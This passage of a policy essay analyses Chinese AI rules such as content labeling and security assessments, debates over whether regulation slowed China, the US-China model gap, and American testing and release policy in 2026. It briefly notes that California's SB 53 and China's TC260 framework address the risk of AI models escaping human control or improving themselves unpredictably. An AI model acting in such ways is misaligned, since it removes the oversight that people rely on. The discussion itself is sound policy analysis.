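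Independent observers were less impressed. In December 2025, ChinaTalk called the measures a "nothingburger". Its writer saw unlabeled AI content on Xiaohongshu (also called Rednote) and WeChat almost every day, and AI-written text was hardly ever labeled. In June 2026, Qian still found many clearly AI-made videos without labels on both platforms. Platforms also marked human work as AI so often that some digital artists livestreamed themselves drawing to prove their pictures were their own. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered to remove labels.

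Some companies charged for the unlabeled copies that the exemption allows. Dreamina, an image and video generator from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, put watermarks on free users' work but let paying customers go without them. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, leaves watermarks off by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. Rednote went further than the rules require. Between January and April 2026, it acted against more than 800,000 accounts run by AI, because it markets itself as a place where people talk to each other.

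The CAC named its first prominent offenders of 2026 in late April. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) identified them as Dreamina, the video editor CapCut and the chatbot app Maoxiang, all ByteDance products. Xinhua reported that the penalties included inquiries, warnings and orders to fix the problem, along with unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible. These were mild for a company of ByteDance's size. The CAC also removed more than 520,000 short videos and penalized 68,000 accounts in the first months of 2026, according to Yicai Global (2026), but that campaign covered misleading and unlabeled videos of all kinds, not only those made with AI.

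So the measures have changed what AI services do more than what people see. They are also a poor test of whether regulation slows AI development, because tagging a finished video takes some engineering time but doesn't affect how a developer trains its next model.

### Does confidence bring control?

Singer and Sheehan argued that China's leaders tighten control over AI when they think Chinese technology is strong, and loosen the rules to concentrate on growth when they think it is weak. The economy has a similar effect, they said, because a government can more easily risk annoying companies when the economy is booming. Singer and Sheehan divided the years since 2017 into four eras.

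In the "Go-Go Era", from 2017 to early 2020, China thought it was behind in AI, so it spent heavily and imposed few rules. In the "Crackdown Era" that followed, the government punished its technology companies and wrote its first two AI regulations. Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition at the time, and the economy had recovered strongly from the first pandemic lockdowns, growing 8.4 percent in 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and China's growth fell to 3.1 percent that year. In the "Catch-Up Era", officials softened the Interim Measures and put off a general AI law.

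The "Crossroads Era" began with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Chinese leaders had regained their confidence in AI technology, but the economy was still weak. Singer and Sheehan wrote that this confidence and the economy had moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, which made Beijing's next steps unusually hard to predict. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, even though DeepSeek had just become famous.

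Singer and Sheehan saw early signs that control was returning. Some DeepSeek employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they might know state secrets, provincial officials were screening the company's potential investors, and the government had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Singer and Sheehan also counted the labeling measures as a sign of tighter control. They took the rise in generative AI services that companies filed with the CAC, from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, as evidence that the agency had grown more confident that it could control what chatbots say.

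The filing figures are weaker evidence than they look. The CAC cleared its first services on 31 August 2023, so that year's 64 filings came in about four months, or roughly 16 a month. The rate in 2024 was 20 a month, a modest increase. The increase also has a simpler explanation. Karman Lucero of Yale Law School wrote in *Trump Is Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025) that the rules for AI developers had become clearer and easier to follow since 2023, although the laws had not changed.

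The labeling measures fit the theory poorly because the CAC published the draft four months before R1's release. They extended a policy that began in the Crackdown Era and continued through the Catch-Up Era. The travel limits fit the theory better, but they protect secrets and talent and do not restrict what a company may build or release.

The broader pattern is still plausible, and Lucero also independently observed that the Communist Party tightens control when it feels strong. But four eras are very few cases, and the first doesn't fit the pattern well. Between 2017 and 2020 the economy grew about 6.5 percent a year while China thought its technology was behind, so confidence and growth arguably didn't match even then.

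The government can also tighten control again for reasons unrelated to confidence. Chinese carmakers had expected it to approve more advanced self-driving systems in 2025. Regulators slowed the approvals after three students died in March in a Xiaomi car that had been using assisted driving, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026).

### What China and California ask of a developer

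California passed its own law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large developers to plan for the possibility that a model escapes human control or causes many deaths, publish their safety plans, and report serious incidents to the state. They don't need the state's approval to release a model.

A Chinese developer has to pass the Interim Measures' security assessment before a public launch. Wang (2026) writes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that developers therefore build information control into the model's design, by leaving politically sensitive material out of the training data and filtering what the model writes. The developer then has to label the output. Singer told The New York Times that OpenAI and Alibaba face quite different legal requirements for testing before release.

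China's requirements are therefore heavier before launch, but they focus on content. California's law addresses catastrophic risks and does not regulate political speech. Which government regulates AI more depends on the risk and the stage of development.

Chinese officials do think about catastrophic risks. In September 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads. The framework is guidance, though, and doesn't legally bind companies as the Interim Measures do.

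The binding rules do burden companies, but it is hard to measure how much. When Zhipu prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that it had to comply with half a dozen or more AI regulations and might not always satisfy the regulators. Companies list even unlikely risks in share-offering documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Investors still valued Zhipu at more than $6 billion.

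### China's measures in 2026

In AI Plus, the State Council encouraged companies to develop AI for companionship and emotional comfort. Four months later, in December 2025, regulators proposed rules to stop people from becoming dependent on such AI. Rules on AI companions have been in force since July 2026. They ban simulated romance with minors, require a reminder to take a break after two hours of use, and forbid companies from copying a real person without consent, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : la Chine adopte de nouvelles orientations* (2026).

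In October 2026, the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued economic guidance that called for carrying out AI Plus in full and for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A week later, the State Council's office told officials to use AI to create jobs and to assess the risk that it would destroy them, Xinhua reported in *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). China still had no general AI law, although one had been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

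## Did regulation slow China? How analysts revised their arguments, mid-2025 to late 2026

By June 2026, the argument that regulation was compatible with AI progress rested on China's record rather than on forecasts. Sheehan (2026) wrote in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations.

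He doesn't pretend that the rules cost nothing. After the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, some companies waited several months for permission to launch. Others looked at the requirements and left generative AI for industrial applications. China's best models were already far behind, and the gap looked likely to widen. Instead it narrowed, and DeepSeek's V3 shook Silicon Valley. (Sheehan dates V3 to early 2025. It came out in December 2024, sixteen months after the rules took effect.)

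Sheehan's main reason is that capital, talent and computing power matter far more than policy, and China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. The second is the way China regulates, which officials call "small, fast, flexible". Each regulation deals with a narrow problem, reuses tools from the one before, and leaves details to technical standards that companies help write. Regulators can therefore fix a bad rule quickly, as the CAC did with its April 2023 draft.

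He denies that regulation caused the catch-up, and he doesn't want Washington to copy Beijing. His main reason is that talent and chips matter much more than policy. If that's right, China's success is weak evidence of whether its policy was good or bad. It does count against the idea that rules this heavy must cripple an AI industry.

### Other explanations for the catch-up

The rules may have been lighter in practice than on paper. Sheehan himself writes that regulators learned from years of meetings with companies and now enforce the rules much more reasonably. Zhang had already found lenient enforcement in 2023 and 2024. The burden on companies was probably heaviest in the first months after August 2023, well before R1.

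In Washington, the most popular explanation for China's progress is copying. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused mainly Chinese entities of exploiting American models (O'Brien 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). A week earlier, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified at a House hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He agreed that Chinese labs had run large distillation campaigns, some through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. But he thought that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese labs had also published real innovations. DeepSeek, for example, found a way to cut the computing and memory a model needs, and the rival lab Z.ai adopted it. Publishing openly let Chinese labs learn from each other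 as well as from Americans.

Chan also mentions chip smuggling and computing power that Chinese labs use abroad. The blogger Scott Alexander went further in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025. He wrote that Chinese labs trained their best-known models mainly on American chips, some stockpiled before the export controls and some smuggled in through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Chan thinks the chip shortage forced Chinese labs to use each chip more efficiently, but Alexander sees no good evidence that their models need less computing power than American ones.

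Sheehan could still be right even if all of this is true, because he claims only that the rules didn't stop China. One country's history can't show how fast China would have moved without them. The companies that left generative AI in 2023 might have built something better than R1, or they might have gone bankrupt. Washington also restricted chip exports in October 2022 and October 2023, before and after the Interim Measures took effect, so any slowdown in those years has at least two possible causes. The gap between the two countries also depends on American progress.

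The rules could have delayed China by several months without anyone being able to tell. That delay would matter, since it is about as long as the whole gap between the US and China today.

### How big is the gap?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points and the best American model, a version of o1, had 1,405. By March 2026 the American lead had grown to 39 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464.

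Stanford HAI converts the 39 points to 2.7 percent and concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". The percentage means little, because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. More informatively, the standard chess formula implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the 5-point lead a year earlier. Arena's ratings also depend on which answers people like, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can tune their models to the site.

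Chinese models were further behind on broader sets of tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. These estimates are compatible with the Arena scores, because a model can be eight months behind on difficult tasks and still write answers that people like almost as much.

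Later estimates vary. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. In October, the state-run China Daily had reported a gap of around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record, although the gap on Arena had been 0.4 percent in February 2025.

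So "largely caught up" described early 2025 better than late 2026. Sheehan accepts that American companies have regained some of their advantage, which he attributes to their money and chips. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan told Congress, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

### What would safety rules cost?

Alexander had once named China as the biggest obstacle to slowing AI down, because American regulations don't bind Chinese labs. His 2025 post was about a different policy, testing and disclosure laws like California's SB 53, which he argued would cost too little to make the US lose the race. His views therefore changed less than the two arguments might suggest.

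His estimate starts from a tenfold American lead in computing power, which he considers worth one to two years. He then works out the price of testing:

- Two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows a large company $25 million.
- He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, which makes the testing about 0.1 percent of the total.
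- People at AI labs told him that delay, complexity and staff would bring the real cost closer to 1 percent.
- He adds another 1 percent for whatever safety campaigners ask for next, such as outside audits.

The lead shrinks from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold lead amounts to one to two years, the loss is three to six days.

Chip exports matter much more on this scale. Alexander cites Institute for Progress projections of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. He complains that David Sacks opposed safety rules because of the race with China while trying to loosen export controls.

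Rohit Krishnan replied to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agreed with most of Alexander's points but not his conclusion, because he thinks the indirect costs of compliance are much larger than the direct ones. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, he wrote, but they slow the company down by far more than 2.5 percent. He also argued that rules tend to accumulate and that talented young researchers may not want to work under them.

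Krishnan has a point about delay, but he doesn't measure it, and the Facebook example is only an impression. China offers better evidence. Testing a chatbot with a few thousand questions costs little, yet some Chinese companies waited months for the result. But most of that delay came from needing permission, which SB 53 doesn't require. Alexander's 2 percent is plausible for rules about testing and disclosure, but it would be far too low for a licensing system with a slow regulator.

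### The LessWrong dispute

Some people who wanted to slow AI down had said that China was too far behind to matter, or that its government cared too much about stability to build anything dangerous. In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, collected such predictions in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* and asked why so few people had admitted their mistakes. One prediction came from Connor Leahy, a prominent voice on AI risk, who had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries".

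Leahy replied that only Americans had been driving the race when he said it, and that others had joined in the two years since. He added that he often changes his views and shouldn't have to qualify every remark on a podcast. Those are fair points, but "no appreciable risk" was a strong claim if two years could make it wrong.

Other replies separated claims that the post had combined. One commenter accepted that people had underestimated Chinese models and had not expected China to release them openly, but wrote that China's refusing to slow down was still only the author's theory. Another, Garrison, argued that a strong Chinese lab doesn't prove that the Chinese state is racing to build general AI, just as OpenAI's success doesn't prove that the American government is. For evidence, he would look for something dramatic, such as the state concentrating much of the country's computing power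 in one project. He did think DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in general AI.

The author answered that China had obviously caught up, regardless of what people called it. This was a good reply to people who had dismissed Chinese labs, but it didn't address Garrison's point. Few of the commenters changed the policies they supported, and Thierer also kept his after admitting to Congress that he had misjudged the gap. One commenter saw DeepSeek as a new reason to slow down, arguing that if Chinese labs follow American ones, slower American progress slows both. Toner, Xiao and Ding had made the same argument in 2023.

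### Is China racing?

China wasn't racing by Garrison's standard in the spring of 2026. The government had made no concerted move to centralize computing power, Transformer reported, and in its March Five-Year Plan it promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He said they take AI very seriously but mainly want it in factories, hospitals and government offices. His fellow guest David Edelman, a former Obama adviser, also disliked the word "race" but thought it described China better than America. In his view, China has real political and economic reasons to compete, while American officials often decide on a policy first and cite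 the race afterwards. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyere of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, also believe that China is more interested in spreading AI than in building the best model. They find this more alarming than a race. In the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), they argue that Beijing wants to supply the world with cheap AI until everyone depends on it, and could then influence what people see and which companies succeed. The success of companies such as ByteDance, Temu and the drone maker DJI, which they cite as evidence, shows that China can sell technology abroad, but they mostly assume that the state could turn those sales into control. They mainly recommend keeping Chinese AI out of the American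 market and promoting American open-source models, rather than deregulating.

Others still see a contest for dominance. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) attributed China's progress to the Communist Party's orders and help, and to "highly suspicious means". In June 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a colleague described an "indefinite race" for global dominance, according to *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks. Mast wanted to keep China from getting American chips.

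China's priorities could also change. Krishnan warned that the Party is very good at redirecting money once it sees a strategic opportunity, and noted that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in superintelligence.

The answer affects which American rules are risky. If the contest is about adoption, safety tests for a few of the most advanced models will hardly affect it, but paperwork for every school and hospital that uses AI could affect it a lot. That is why Alexander made an exception for Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he thought could do real damage that nobody could measure in computing power.

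### American testing and release policy in 2026

In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order that asked AI companies to let the government test powerful new models 90 days before release. He canceled the ceremony hours before it was due to start. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a slightly weaker version, with a voluntary 30-day testing period. Sheehan wrote his article in response, and pointed out that China's compulsory tests are far more burdensome than either version.

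The administration then became much stricter. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and access was not fully restored until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

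RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. CNBC ran a similar warning, and TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) summarized it, emphasizing cheap, open Chinese models that were already attracting large technology companies. Losing customers is a more believable danger than slower innovation, because a company that suddenly can't use an American model has a good reason to try a Chinese one it can run itself.

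It is much harder to see how less than three weeks of restrictions could have improved Chinese models. Kimi K3, the model Sacks cited in July, came out on the 16th, and its developer must have started work on it well before June. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports tests by the British and American governments, also found the model significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking, the main concern of the June order.

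Still, Anthropic's 19-day wait was at least three times the delay implied by Alexander's estimate for safety rules. His estimate covered predictable laws, while a sudden order caused the wait, but companies have to deal with both.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. On 13 September a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. He replied that America was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost America its edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not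 real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that both American camps really wanted to contain China. (Chen and Qi write for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and took the American remarks from Reuters.)

Johnson had a better case than Trump had in May. If America stopped and China didn't, a seven-month lead would last about seven months, or somewhat longer if Chinese labs depend on American advances. A voluntary 30-day test threatens that lead far less. Amodei had also allowed for the risk that China wouldn't stop, since the last stage of his plan is a global agreement that includes China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments held talks on AI that same month, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

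Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, objected that Amodei's plan treats China as a difficult country to be brought in last to a system that America and its allies have yet to build. She wrote that China already has registration, security assessments and government oversight, which perform some of the functions of the independent evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies. These institutions do exist, but the compulsory assessments mainly test for forbidden content. On the dangers that worry Amodei, her argument relies on the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which is only guidance.
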